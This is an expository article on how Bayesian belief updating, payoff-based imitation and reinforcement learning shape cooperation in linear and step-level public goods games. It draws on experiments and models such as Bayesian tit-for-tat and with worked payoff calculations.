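# Bayesian Belief Updating in Public Goods Games, Compared with Pairwise Comparison and Reinforcement Learning

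## The public goods game and three ways of learning in it

A public goods game models a situation in which a group can produce something that benefits all its members, but each member does best by letting the others contribute. Flood defences and clean air are examples. Economists run the game with volunteers who play for real money, and biologists and physicists study it with equations and simulations, chiefly to learn when cooperation survives even though each player gains more by being selfish.

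Players who meet repeatedly learn something from each round and may change how much they contribute. Researchers call the procedure a player uses to make this change an update rule. A player may revise a belief about how cooperative the group is (Bayesian updating), copy someone who earned more (pairwise comparison), or repeat whatever has paid well so far (reinforcement learning). Whether a group keeps cooperating could depend on which rule its members use.

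### One round of the game

Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, ran a standard version at the University of Zurich. Each of four players receives 20 tokens and decides in private how many to keep and how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, whoever put it there. This amounts to multiplying the contributions by 1.6 and dividing the result equally. The 1.6 is the multiplication factor, written r, and the 0.4 is the marginal per capita return, which equals r divided by the group size G. A player's earnings for the round are:

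20 − own contribution + 0.4 × (sum of all four contributions)

The table shows what a player earns by keeping or giving everything when each of the other three players also keeps or gives everything.

| Others who give all 20 | Earnings from keeping everything | Earnings from giving everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 8 |
| 1 | 28 | 16 |
| 2 | 36 | 24 |
| 3 | 44 | 32 |

If all four players give everything, each earns 32. If nobody gives, each keeps the original 20. A lone free rider among three full contributors earns 44, and a lone full contributor among three free riders earns 8.

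In every row, a player earns 12 tokens more by keeping everything than by contributing everything. Each token put into the project returns 0.4 to its owner, a loss of 0.6, so contributing all 20 loses 12. The others' choices change how much a player earns but not this gap, so a player who cares only about their own money gives nothing, whatever they expect the others to do. Each contributed token also brings 0.4 to each of the three other players, 1.2 in all, so four selfish players end up with 20 apiece when they could have had 32 by contributing everything.

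Economists call this game linear because every token adds the same amount, however many are already in the pot. A linear game poses a dilemma when r lies between 1 and G. If r is below 1, the group gets back less than the giver puts in, so it does best when nobody gives. If r is above G, contributors get back more than they put in, so the selfish choice is to give everything. Some studies use a step-level game instead, in which the group receives the good only if enough members contribute. A single contribution can then decide whether anyone gets the reward, so giving can be the selfish choice for a player whose group is just short of the threshold.

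Much of the theory simplifies further, to pairs of players who can only cooperate or defect. It usually uses the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, which is the benefit a cooperative act gives the partner divided by its cost to the cooperator. When a pair plays the linear game with r = 1.6, contributing a token costs its owner 0.2 (1 paid in, 0.8 returned) and gives the partner 0.8, so b/c is 4. With four players, the same r triples the cost of contributing a token, and the benefit goes to three people who may each respond differently, so applying results for pairs to groups requires care.

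### Playing again

Repeating the game does not by itself give selfish players a reason to contribute. If everyone knows which round is the last, nobody has a selfish reason to contribute in that round. Nobody then has a reason to build up goodwill in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

This changes when the players don't know when the game will end. *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (Wang, Hilbe and Zhang, 2026) derives the equilibria of infinitely repeated two-player games, the outcomes from which neither player would gain by deviating alone. Between equal partners in the linear game, full contribution by both is an equilibrium because each can respond to a cut in the other's contribution by cutting their own. Universal free riding is also an equilibrium, as are infinitely many other outcomes. The theory therefore shows which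 outcomes patient players could sustain, but not which of these they would learn to play.

In the laboratory, people usually contribute about half of their endowment at first and less as the game goes on. Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, pooled 237 linear games with 17,940 participants and found that contributions averaged 49% of the endowment in the first round and then fell by 2.4 percentage points a round. Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same pattern as typical.

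Contributions do not always decline, though. Wang and colleagues had students in Beijing play in pairs for 20 to 25 rounds, with the exact number chosen at random, and equal partners kept contributing about 70% of their endowment. Contributions did decline in equal groups of four. Group size may not be the only cause, because each token contributed returned 0.8 to each member of a pair but only 0.4 to each member of a group of four.

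### What a player has to see

A Bayesian player needs to see what others contribute. The player starts with a prior, a spread of probabilities over how cooperative the group might be, and after each round shifts probability towards the possibilities that made the observed contributions likely. This update does not use anyone's earnings. In the model of *Herd Behaviour in Public Goods Games* (2024), players infer the group's pattern of giving from the distribution of contributions and move towards it, without trying to raise their own earnings or the group's. Beliefs alone do not determine what a player gives. A purely selfish player in a single round of the linear game free rides regardless of belief, as the table shows, so beliefs can affect contributions only if the player has a reason to act on them, such as wanting to match the others or hoping to influence later rounds.

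In pairwise comparison, a player needs to know another player's payoff and the strategy that earned it. The player picks someone, usually at random, compares earnings, and is more likely to copy that person the further ahead they are. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) calls this kind of learning imitation learning, but acknowledges that in recent experiments people often went by what others did rather than what others earned.

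The information needed for pairwise comparison can also be hard to get. A contribution is visible, but a strategy such as "give if most others gave last time" covers many situations, so a few rounds of watching may not reveal it. *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games* (Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) makes this objection. Earnings are easier to work out in the linear game. Players with equal endowments receive equal shares of the pot, so whoever gave less earned more, and anyone who sees individual contributions and understands the rules can rank the whole group by earnings. But Fischbacher and Gächter told their participants only the group's total contribution, so participants could work out what the others gave on average but couldn't identify a successful neighbour.

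A reinforcement learner needs to know only their own actions and payoffs. The player keeps a score for each action, raises or lowers it depending on how well the action pays, and chooses high-scoring actions more often. Nax, Burton-Chellew and colleagues ran an experiment in which participants had only this information, a condition they call a black box. Participants did not know what game they were playing and saw nothing of the other players, only what their own choices had earned them. Such learning is noisy in a public goods game. In the four-player example, a player's own choice changes their earnings by at most 12 tokens, while the other three players' choices can change them by 24. Someone who earned 32 tokens by giving everything when the others did too, and 20 by giving nothing when the others gave nothing, would learn to favour giving, even though giving lowers a player's own earnings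 whatever the others do.

In a round where three members give 20 tokens each and the fourth gives nothing, a Bayesian contributor who expected more than the others' average of 13.3 will now expect less from the group. A contributor who copies others may happen to compare their own payoff of 24 tokens with the free rider's 44 and stop giving. A reinforcement learner sees just their own 24 tokens and can compare that payoff only with earlier ones. Any of the three might give less next time, so a fall in average contributions is weak evidence for one rule over another. To tell the rules apart, researchers have to vary what players can see, ask them what they expect, or fit competing models to individual choices.

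People may not keep to one rule either. Hausladen and colleagues note that models combining reinforcement with belief updating have fitted behaviour in repeated games better than models using only one of them. *When groups attract* (2026) cites an experiment in which people preferred to follow whichever learning rule had more reliably predicted rewards for them.

### Three meanings of sustaining cooperation

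Most studies of these rules ask in some form whether cooperation lasts, and they do not all mean the same thing by it.

Experimenters consider cooperation lasting if contributions stay up throughout a session, often ten or twenty rounds. By that standard, cooperation lasted among the equal pairs in Beijing but not in the average group in Burton-Chellew and West's collection.

Researchers who run evolutionary simulations measure the share of cooperators that a population settles at as its members copy one another or learn over thousands of steps. *When groups attract* is one such study, and it tracks cooperation alongside two ways of imitating, one based on individuals and one on groups. By this measure, a population that settles at 30% cooperators has sustained cooperation, although an experimenter who saw contributions fall from 50% to 30% would report a decline.

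Theorists who work with payoff matrices ask whether a strategy is evolutionarily stable, meaning that once everyone uses it, a few players using another strategy cannot displace it. A stable strategy need not be cooperative, and plain selfishness is often stable. *Inferring to C or not to C* (Patra, Sengupta and colleagues, 2023) found conditions in which always defecting and Bayesian tit-for-tat are each stable against the other. Bayesian tit-for-tat infers how an opponent responds and then responds the same way. Under these conditions, the population's initial mix of strategies determines which one prevails. Cooperators and defectors may also coexist indefinitely even though neither strategy is stable on its own, and researchers who run simulations would count this as a success.

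Patra and colleagues (2025) used two of these measures. They worked out where Bayesian tit-for-tat is stable, and they measured how much a model population of 100 cooperated with and without that strategy. Their model uses two of the update rules, but at different levels. The Bayesian player learns from round to round within each repeated game, and a comparison of payoffs between players then decides which strategies spread. Because copying determines which strategies succeed, we cannot learn from these results how belief updating would do as a rival to copying.

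### The comparison nobody had made

The idea of setting all three rules against one another in a public goods game comes from the closing discussion of the 2023 paper. Patra and colleagues had studied two-player games in which a Bayesian player faces an opponent with a fixed way of responding. They noted that players using pairwise comparison or reinforcement learning seek a better payoff, whereas the Bayesian player tries to work out what the opponent is doing, which may or may not lead to higher earnings.

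In the discussion, they suggested that each member of a group would "update her belief about cooperation levels of the group and tune her actions" to it. They thought it would be interesting to compare such learning with the other two rules, but left that for later work. The journal version, Patra, Sengupta and colleagues (2024), repeats the suggestion and adds the case of a Bayesian learner who plays the best response to their belief. In a single round of the linear game, this learner would give nothing, since that is the best response to every belief. The case is interesting only when later rounds or a step-level reward make the best choice depend on what the others do. The 2025 follow-up still covers only two players.

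"Tune her actions" could mean matching the inferred level of cooperation, undercutting it or exceeding it. Patra and colleagues tried all three against single opponents. Undercutting resisted a larger set of opponents, while exceeding the inferred level did better when b/c was high.

Information is probably the harder problem. If Bayesian players see only contributions while copiers see everyone's earnings, and one group cooperates more, the cause may be what its members saw and have little to do with how they learned from it. The Bayesian player's beliefs are also harder to specify in a group than against a single opponent, because each member has their own pattern of behaviour and the player often sees only the total contribution.

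## Theory: how a Bayesian player learns the cooperation level of a group

The simplest way to form a belief about a whole group is to treat its other members as interchangeable. Suppose each of the n other members either contributes or doesn't, and does so with the same probability θ in every round, independently of everyone else. The player does not know θ, so learning how cooperative the group is means estimating this one number.

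### Counting contributors

The usual prior for an unknown probability θ is the Beta distribution, a family of curves over the values from 0 to 1. Two positive numbers, a and b, set its shape. The height of the curve at θ is proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1), and its mean is a/(a+b). Beta(1,1) is flat, Beta(2,2) has a low, wide peak, and Beta(20,20) has a tall, narrow one. All three have a mean of 0.5, but a player who starts from Beta(20,20) is much more confident that θ is near 0.5.

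If k of the n others contribute, the probability of that outcome is proportional to θ^k × (1−θ)^(n−k). Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this probability, so the exponents add up and the new belief is Beta(a+k, b+n−k). The player only has to add the number of contributors to a and the number of free riders to b. A Beta(2,2) prior therefore works like having already seen four decisions, two of them contributions.

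The mean of the new belief is (a+k)/(a+b+n), which is the same as:

new belief = old belief + w × (k/n − old belief), where w = n/(a+b+n)

The part in brackets is the surprise, the gap between the share of others who contributed and the share the player expected. The belief moves by a fraction w of that gap, where w is the weight on new evidence. This weight shrinks each round because a+b grows by n.

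In the table, a player with a Beta(2,2) prior watches three others, of whom two contribute in the first round, one in the second and none in the third. The last column shows the beliefs of a learner who sees the same rounds but always moves 42% of the way from the previous belief to the share of others who just contributed. This is about the weight that Fischbacher and Gächter estimated from the beliefs their participants reported.

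| Round | Others who contribute | Bayesian belief after the round | Its mean | Weight on new evidence | Belief with a constant weight of 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | Beta(2,2) | 0.50 | – | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 of 3 | Beta(4,3) | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 1 of 3 | Beta(5,5) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0 of 3 | Beta(5,8) | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

The two learners start with the same belief and end 11 percentage points apart. The Bayesian's final belief gives each of the three rounds a weight of 23% and the prior 31%. The constant-weight learner's final belief gives 42% to the last round, 24% to the second, 14% to the first and 20% to the starting belief. If the rounds had come in the opposite order, with nobody contributing at first and two people contributing at the end, the Bayesian would still have finished at 0.38, but the constant-weight learner would have finished at 0.46.

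The gap widens in a long game. By round 20 the Bayesian's weight has fallen to 0.05, so a round in which nobody contributes would lower a belief of 0.50 only to 0.48. The same round would take the other learner from 0.50 to 0.29.

### When a constant weight makes sense

The Bayesian ignores the order of events because the model assumes that θ never changes. If θ changes, old rounds are poorer evidence than recent ones, and a Bayesian should discount them.

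A simple way to do this is to multiply both a and b by a number below 1, say 0.58, before adding each round's counts. This keeps the mean the same but widens the curve, as it should if the group may have changed since the last round. With three other players, the total a+b then settles at 3/0.42, or about seven decisions, and the weight on new evidence settles at 0.42. The constant-weight learner in the table therefore behaves like a Bayesian who remembers little more than two rounds.

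Whether such a short memory is sensible depends on how fast the group changes. Suppose θ takes a random step each round, with standard deviation s. The share of contributors among n others is a noisy measurement of θ, with variance v = θ(1−θ)/n. The best weight then settles near the value that satisfies w²/(1−w) = s²/v. This result comes from the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity. With three others and θ around 0.5, a weight of 0.42 is right if θ typically moves by about 16 percentage points a round.

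That is a lot of movement compared with the average decline in Burton-Chellew and West's collection, which was 2.4 points a round. For random steps of that size, the formula gives a weight of only 0.08. The comparison is rough, because individual groups swing more than the average does, and a player who knew that contributions tend to fall could build the decline into the forecast. But it suggests that a person with a weight of 0.42 is either in a very changeable group or overreacting to the last round.

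### The naive part of the naive Bayesian

In *Expectation Formation in Step-Level Public Good Games*, Offerman, Sonnemans and Schram (2001) used what they call the naive Bayesian model to represent belief learning in general. A naive Bayesian player updates correctly but does not think strategically. Such a player learns about the others as they would learn about a biased coin, without asking why people contribute or how they will react. Offerman and colleagues tested the model against the beliefs of real players, and the results favoured it.

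A single θ also leaves out the differences between people. Suppose two of the three others always give and the third never does. The naive Bayesian's belief approaches 2/3, which is the correct average. But a player who assumes that each of the three contributes independently with probability 2/3 expects all three to contribute in about 30% of rounds, and this never happens. A player could avoid this mistake by keeping a separate Beta distribution for each member, but only if they can see individual contributions rather than just the group's total.

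The naive model also leaves out the player's own influence, which is a more serious omission. Suppose a partner always repeats the player's last move. A naive Bayesian who has always cooperated sees only cooperation, concludes that θ is close to 1, and expects the partner to keep cooperating even after the player defects. The Bayesian player in the work of Patra and colleagues can learn otherwise, because that player separately estimates p, the probability that the opponent cooperates after the player cooperated, and q, the probability that the opponent cooperates after the player defected. If the player cooperated with probability c in the previous round, the probability of now seeing cooperation is pc + q(1−c). This expression replaces θ in Bayes' rule.

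This is harder in a group of four, where the player has twelve probabilities to learn. There are four for each of the other three members, who might respond differently to zero, one, two or three contributors among the people they face. Some of these situations may rarely occur. For example, in a group that contributes nothing, nobody finds out how the others would respond to full contribution.

### What a belief does in the linear game

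Even an accurate estimate of θ doesn't by itself determine how much a player contributes. In the linear game, a selfish player who considers only the current round contributes the same amount whatever the estimate.

Altruism, at least in its simplest form, doesn't make beliefs matter either. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, studied pairs of players who each add some fraction of the partner's earnings to their own. A player cooperates if that fraction exceeds a cutoff, which can depend on how likely the partner is to cooperate. Greed is what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, and fear is what a player loses by cooperating with a defector. When greed and fear are equal, the cutoff is the same whatever the player believes about the partner.

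In the linear game, the gain from defecting is the same whatever the others give. In a pair with 20 tokens each and r = 1.6, defecting gains 4 tokens whether the partner gives everything or nothing. A player will therefore give everything if they value the partner's tokens at a quarter of their own or more, and nothing otherwise, whatever they expect the partner to do. With four players and the same r, the cutoff rises to a half, and beliefs still don't affect the choice.

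Beliefs matter to conditional cooperators, people who give more when they expect others to, and to the matching players of *Herd Behaviour in Public Goods Games*. Even small departures from exact matching add up over time. Suppose four identical players can give any share of their endowment, start by expecting 50% from each other, and always give nine tenths of what they expect. Exact matching would keep contributions at 50%, but with a constant weight of 0.42 they fall from 45% in the first round to 31% in the tenth. With the shrinking weight from a Beta(2,2) prior, they fall only to 38%, because the players learn more slowly that the others are also giving slightly less than expected.

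Future rounds can give a selfish player a reason to contribute, but only if the player drops the naive assumption. Take the four-player game with 20 tokens and r = 1.6, and suppose that after each round there is a 90% chance of another. The three others are either all reciprocators, who give everything until somebody fails to, or all free riders. Against reciprocators, giving everything earns 32 tokens a round for ten rounds on average, or 320. Free riding earns 44 once and then 20 a round for nine more rounds on average, or 224, which is 96 less. Against free riders, giving everything once and then stopping costs 12 tokens. If p is the probability that the others are reciprocators, contributing in the first round is worth the risk when 96p > 12(1−p), or when p is above 1/9.

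Very little optimism is enough to start cooperation in this example, but it has to be optimism about how the others will respond. A naive Bayesian has no belief about that. A player who thinks θ does not depend on their own actions will free ride in the linear game, no matter how many rounds are left.

### When a few contributions are enough

In a step-level game, beliefs matter even to a selfish player who considers only the current round. Suppose there are four players, the group needs two contributions, success is worth 10 to every member and contributing costs 3. A player's contribution changes the outcome only if exactly one of the three others contributes. If none of them does, the group fails either way, and if two or more do, it succeeds either way. A player who is sure of θ puts the chance of being decisive at 3θ(1−θ)² and contributes if 10 times that chance exceeds 3.

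At θ = 0.5 the chance is 0.375, so contributing is worth 3.75 and the player contributes. At θ = 0.1 the chance is 0.243, because the others will probably contribute too little, and at θ = 0.7 it is 0.189, because they will probably contribute enough without the player. The player does not contribute in either case. Contributing is worthwhile when θ is between about 0.13 and 0.59.

A Bayesian player is uncertain about θ, so to get the chance of being decisive, 3θ(1−θ)² must be averaged over the whole Beta distribution. The next table gives this chance for the player whose belief moved from Beta(2,2) to Beta(5,8) earlier.

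| Belief | Mean | Chance of being decisive | Expected gain, against a cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2,2) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 3.0 |
| Beta(4,3) | 0.57 | 0.29 | 2.9 |
| Beta(5,5) | 0.50 | 0.34 | 3.4 |
| Beta(5,8) | 0.38 | 0.40 | 4.0 |

At the start, the player is exactly indifferent between contributing and keeping their money, although someone certain that θ = 0.5 would contribute. This is because the uncertain player gives some weight to very low and very high values of θ, where one more contribution rarely changes anything. The player keeps their money after seeing two people contribute, but contributes after two disappointing rounds. A conditional cooperator would do the opposite, so the same learning process can produce opposite behaviour depending on the game and on what the player wants.

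Real players do not always choose the option with the highest expected payoff, so *Quantal response models in step-level public good games (1998)* adds noise to the naive Bayesian model. When fitted to experimental data, this version gives more promising results than an equilibrium model with noise.

A threshold doesn't always give selfish players a reason to contribute. In *Neural computations underlying strategic social decision-making in groups* (Park, Sestito and colleagues, 2019), groups of five played 15-round step-level games. Contributing cost 1 unit, and every member received 2 units if enough players contributed, with the threshold set at either two or four. If the others contribute independently with the same probability, the chance that a player's contribution is decisive is at most about 0.42 at either threshold. The expected gain from contributing is then at most about 0.84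 units, less than the cost, so a selfish player who considers only the current round should never contribute.

Participants contributed anyway, and more often when the group needed four contributions than when it needed two. The model that best fitted their choices combines the immediate gain from contributing with the rewards the group can expect over the remaining rounds. Both parts use a belief about the others that shifts by a fraction of the difference between what the participant expected and what happened. On average, the immediate gain received 65% of the weight. A version with only the immediate gain fitted worse, even though it allowed for altruism and a personal cost of contributing. This supports the idea that people look beyond the current round. It is weaker evidence about how they expect to influence one another, because a computer program played the other four members without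 the participants knowing.

### When the others are learning too

So far θ has been a fixed property of the group that the player tries to learn. But if everyone is learning, each player's belief changes the θ that the others are trying to learn.

Even a small group can fail to coordinate. Suppose four identical players in the step-level game above each act as if sure that θ = 0.5 and update with a constant weight of 0.42. All four contribute. Each sees the other three contribute, raises their belief to 0.71 and decides that the group no longer needs their contribution. Nobody contributes in the next round, beliefs fall to 0.41, and all four contribute again. The players keep alternating in this way. The group wastes two contributions in one round and gets nothing in the next, for an average of 3.5 per player, whereas two steady contributors would have brought an average of 8.5. Shrinking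 weights wouldn't help much, because beliefs would converge on the correct long-run rate of 0.59 while the players still contributed all together or not at all. Differences between players, or noise in their choices, would break up the pattern.

Hashidate gives a similar example of beliefs and behaviour repeatedly changing in response to each other. In one two-player game where greed exceeds fear, 57% of players cooperate at equilibrium. But if everyone responds only to the last cooperation rate, the rate can alternate between 50% and 64%. In this example, beliefs settle at 57% if players move them only part of the way towards the latest rate.

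Hashidate finds that when fear exceeds greed, expecting cooperation makes people more willing to cooperate, and two opposite outcomes can both be equilibria. In the example, mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator loses 2. Players' altruism levels are evenly spread between one third and 1. With the same payoffs and players, everyone cooperates if everyone expects cooperation, and everyone defects if everyone expects defection.

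Hashidate's game lasts one round, so players don't learn. Adding learning seems to favour full cooperation over none. If players expect 10% of others to cooperate, 14% will do so. Expecting 14% leads to 20%, and expecting 20% leads to 27%. If beliefs follow behaviour, they keep rising towards full cooperation, and only players who start out completely pessimistic stay at zero. A different distribution of altruism among players could reverse this. Hashidate also shows that doubt can undo cooperation. Players who don't trust their own belief give more weight to pessimistic possibilities, and below a certain level of confidence they stop cooperating even if the original belief was right.

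#### Large groups that match

*Herd Behaviour in Public Goods Games* follows 100 or 1,000 learners who want only to match the group. They can give 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 units, so their prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta from two options to many and has one parameter α for each amount. If c of n players chose an amount, the learner gives that amount next time with probability (c+α)/(n+α₀), where α₀ is the sum of the six α's. Both priors in the study are very weak. In one, every α is ½, so α₀ is 3 and the first round seen in a group of 100 has a weight of 97%. The other takes its proportions from real first-round behaviour, and its α's add up to 1.

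Because the prior is so weak, the learners mostly resample what the group just did, and chance strongly affects the outcome. In groups of 100 with the uninformative prior, some runs settled around the middle or above, while others drifted to low contributions. In groups of 1,000, 98% of runs were much alike. Sampling error should produce this difference. If half the group gives a certain amount, chance typically shifts that share by 5 percentage points among 100 players but by only 1.6 among 1,000.

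The result changed when the simulated groups included a few stubborn players, with 5% always giving everything and 6% always giving nothing. In groups of 100 with the realistic prior, most learners then ended up at one extreme or the other in 86% of runs. This resembled two experiments with 100 people who saw the full distribution of contributions. In simulated groups of 1,000, contributions mostly stayed around the middle, but the one experiment of that size resembled the smaller experiments.

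In this model, matching neither favours nor discourages cooperation. The group keeps its initial level of cooperation, except where chance or players who never adjust their behaviour shift it. The multiplication factor has no effect, so the model cannot explain why a group might give more when giving is more productive.

#### Networks where everyone has to contribute

Payoffs matter more in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in the All-or-Nothing Public Goods game on Networks* (Meylahn, 2025). Despite the title, its players are belief learners in the sense used here, because they track what others do and don't track their own past payoffs. Each round, a randomly chosen player and all of that player's neighbours on a network play a game in which keeping one's money pays 1, while contributing pays a reward λ if everyone in the group contributes and 0 otherwise. Each player draws a new λ every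 round and sees it before choosing.

A player's belief x is the probability they assign to another player contributing. After each game, x moves a constant fraction of the way towards the share of the other players who contributed. In a group of size k, the player expects all the others to contribute with probability x^(k−1), and contributes if λ × x^(k−1) is at least 1. Players therefore need a much higher belief to contribute in a large group. With a belief of 0.9, the probability that all the others contribute is 81% in a group of three but 43% in a group of nine.

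Meylahn proves that on any connected network, under mild conditions on the rewards, the whole population eventually either contributes forever or defects forever. The proof has two steps. First, when every belief is close to 0, each further round of defection shrinks beliefs by the same fraction. The chance that anyone contributes then falls fast enough that, with positive probability, nobody ever contributes again. For the same reason, when every belief is close to 1, there is a positive probability that nobody ever defects again. Second, from any other state, chance can bring all beliefs close to 0 or all beliefs close to 1. Because the number of rounds is unlimited, the population eventually reaches one of these extremes and stays there.

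This can take a very long time. Meylahn simulated 50 players with a weight of 0.3 for up to 10 million rounds. Meylahn placed the players at random in a square and linked each one to everyone within a certain radius, so a larger radius meant more neighbours and larger games. Each row of the table covers 500 runs.

| Radius | All contribute | All defect | Still mixed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
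| 0.15 | 48% | 0% | 52% |
| 0.20 | 0% | 36.6% | 63.4% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 94.8% | 5.2% |
| 0.30 | 0% | 99.4% | 0.6% |

In the mixed runs, players in sparse parts of the network trusted their neighbours, while players in crowded parts did not. Uneven connections seem to sustain this mix. When Meylahn put the players on a ring where everyone had the same number of neighbours, every run ended in either full contribution or full defection. Runs with groups of three always ended in contribution, runs with groups of seven or nine always ended in defection, and runs with groups of five split almost evenly between the two.

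The tipping point is at five because of the rewards Meylahn chose. With these rewards, a player who expects each of the others to contribute with probability x contributes with probability x^((k−1)/4) in a group of size k. In a group of five this equals x, so players contribute as often as they expect others to. In smaller groups they contribute more often than that, which raises beliefs, and in larger groups less often, which lowers them. The rewards are generous, because half the time success pays at least 16 times as much as defecting. Lower rewards would move the tipping point to smaller groups.

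This game also favors cooperation more than the linear one does, because a player who is sure that everyone else will contribute earns the most by contributing too. Belief learning can therefore sustain cooperation here even among players who care only about the next payoff.

The proof relies on the weight being constant, because with a constant weight a short run of bad luck can always wipe out trust, however long it took to build. Meylahn leaves open whether a weight that falls over time would make the mixed states permanent. The Bayesian who counts contributors has a weight that falls over time, so the theorem doesn't show what a network of those players would do.

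## Theory: contests between Bayesian learners and fixed strategies

The belief learners described so far mostly played with others of their own kind. In a mixed population, they must also earn as much as players who don't learn, or they will disappear as people copy whoever earns more. Researchers have studied such contests almost entirely in two-player games, where a Bayesian can work out how a particular opponent responds.

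### Bayesian tit-for-tat, step by step

In *Inferring to cooperate*, Patra, Sengupta and colleagues (2024) match a Bayesian player with an opponent who has a fixed reactive strategy (p, q). The opponent cooperates with probability p after the player cooperates and with probability q after the player defects. Always-defect is (0,0), always-cooperate is (1,1), and ordinary tit-for-tat, which repeats the other player's last move, is (1,0).

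In Bayesian tit-for-tat, the Bayesian player doesn't know the opponent's pair. In the simulations, the player considers 121 possible pairs, with p and q each running from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and initially gives them equal probability. After each round, the player updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, with pc + q(1−c) as the likelihood of cooperation, where c is again the player's own probability of cooperating in the previous round. The player then adopts the most probable pair as their own strategy for the next round, choosing at random if several tie.

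Beliefs can jump to an extreme after a single round. The player's initial c is 0.5, so the likelihood of cooperation is (p+q)/2, which is largest at (1,1). If the opponent cooperates in the first round, (1,1) becomes the most probable pair and the player cooperates unconditionally in the second. If the opponent defects, the likelihood is (2−p−q)/2, so (0,0) becomes the most probable pair and the player defects. The evidence hardly justifies this reaction. After one cooperation, the probability of (1,1) rises only from 0.8% to 1.7%. A player who used the average of p over all the pairs would raise p only from 0.5 to 0.6.

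If the opponent cooperates in the first round and defects in the second, the joint likelihood of the two observations is proportional to (p+q)(2−p−q), which is largest when p+q = 1. Eleven pairs, from (0,1) to (1,0), tie for this maximum, so the player may adopt any of these strategies, including tit-for-tat and its exact opposite.

This confusion arises partly because the likelihood uses the player's probability of cooperating instead of the player's actual move. Someone who remembers cooperating in the first round could treat the opponent's defection in the second as evidence about p alone. With c = 0.5, the defection counts equally against p and q. In the simulations, beliefs still approach the opponent's true strategy, but only over many rounds.

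Patra and colleagues also tried two variants. The less reciprocal one multiplies both inferred probabilities of cooperating by 1−ν, and the more generous one multiplies both inferred probabilities of defecting by 1−γ. If the inferred probabilities of cooperating are (0.8, 0.3) and ν and γ are both 0.3, the less reciprocal player uses (0.56, 0.21) and the generous player uses (0.86, 0.51). The less reciprocal player always defects when ν is 1, and the generous player always cooperates when γ is 1.

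### Which strategies can displace which

Patra and colleagues tested these Bayesian players against 2,601 reactive strategies, spaced evenly across the full range of p and q. For each strategy, they checked whether a few players using it could spread among Bayesians, and whether a few Bayesians could spread among its users. They set b/c to 2 or 10 and the probability of another round to 0.75 or 0.99, which gives an expected length of 4 or 100 rounds.

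In short games with b/c = 2, Bayesian tit-for-tat was stable against reactive strategies with p+q above 1 and q above about 0.25. Reactive strategies were stable against it when p+q was below 1 and p was below about 0.75. The Bayesian players therefore resisted cooperative opponents and lost to selfish ones. This makes sense if they learn so little in four rounds that they choose almost at random. A player who chooses at random gives less than a cooperative opponent and more than a selfish one, and in a short game the player who gives less usually earns more.

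Patra and colleagues use the same idea to estimate the boundaries in long games. They treat the Bayesian player as a coin-tosser with the fixed strategy (0.5, 0.5), because the inferred pair moves around so much early on. A reactive strategy is then stable if (p+q−1)(p−q−c/b) is positive, so the boundaries are p+q = 1 and q = p−c/b. The first factor is positive when the strategy cooperates with a coin-tosser more than half the time. The second is positive when cooperating with a reactive opponent raises a player's payoff. Cooperating costs c and raises the chance that the opponent cooperates in the next round by p−q, which is worth b(p−q). A reactive strategy therefore resists invasion by coin-tossers if it cooperates more than they do and cooperation raises payoffs, or if it cooperates less and cooperation lowers them.

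Whether Bayesians can keep out a reactive strategy depends on what they eventually learn. In a long game, they come to match a reactive opponent, so the opponent earns about as much as it would against a copy of itself. Two Bayesians cooperate about half the time, while two copies of a selfish strategy (p+q below 1) cooperate less often. A selfish newcomer therefore earns less than the Bayesians earn with each other, and a cooperative newcomer (p+q above 1) earns more. Together with the two boundaries, this argument gives the following approximate picture for long games.

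| Reactive strategy | Cooperating with it doesn't pay (q > p−c/b) | Cooperating with it pays (q < p−c/b) |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly defects with its own kind (p+q < 1) | Both strategies stable | Only Bayesian tit-for-tat stable |
| Mostly cooperates with its own kind (p+q > 1) | The two coexist | Only the reactive strategy stable |

The simulated boundaries at a continuation probability of 0.99 were close to these lines. Raising b/c from 2 to 10 moves the line q = p−c/b and expands each of the two cells on the right from about 6% to about 20% of all reactive strategies. A higher b/c therefore helps Bayesian learners against some opponents, but it also lets more cooperative reciprocators displace them.

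Always-defect and always-cooperate both belong in the left-hand column. Patra and colleagues estimated average payoffs for these two cases. The next table gives the values at b/c = 10, in units of c. In their model, even these two strategies cooperate or defect with equal probability in the first round. If the opponent's first move is typical of their strategy, the Bayesian player copies it from then on. If it isn't, Patra and colleagues assume for their estimate that the Bayesian player cooperates or defects with equal probability for the rest of the game.

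| Fixed strategy | Two players using it | Fixed player against a Bayesian | Bayesian against a fixed player | Two Bayesians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 0 | 2.5 | −0.25 | 4.5 |
| Always-cooperate | 9 | 6.5 | 9.25 | 4.5 |

Always-defect can't spread among Bayesians, because a defector earns 2.5 while the Bayesians earn 4.5 with each other. Bayesian tit-for-tat can't spread among defectors either, because a lone Bayesian loses 0.25 a round while the defectors lose nothing. Bayesian tit-for-tat and always-cooperate can each invade the other, so the two coexist. A Bayesian among cooperators earns slightly more than they do, and a cooperator among Bayesians earns 6.5 while the Bayesians earn 4.5.

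By this estimate, always-defect can invade unless b/c is above 2. In the long simulations, it failed to invade even when b/c was 2, probably because the estimate treats some Bayesian learners as choosing at random forever, when they should have noticed that their opponent keeps defecting.

Two Bayesian learners earn half of what they would under full cooperation. In a quarter of games both cooperate in the first round and keep cooperating, and in another quarter both defect and keep defecting. In the rest, they start with different moves and their beliefs drift. Neither has a fixed strategy for the other to learn, so an unlucky start can make both pessimistic about a partner who was willing to cooperate.

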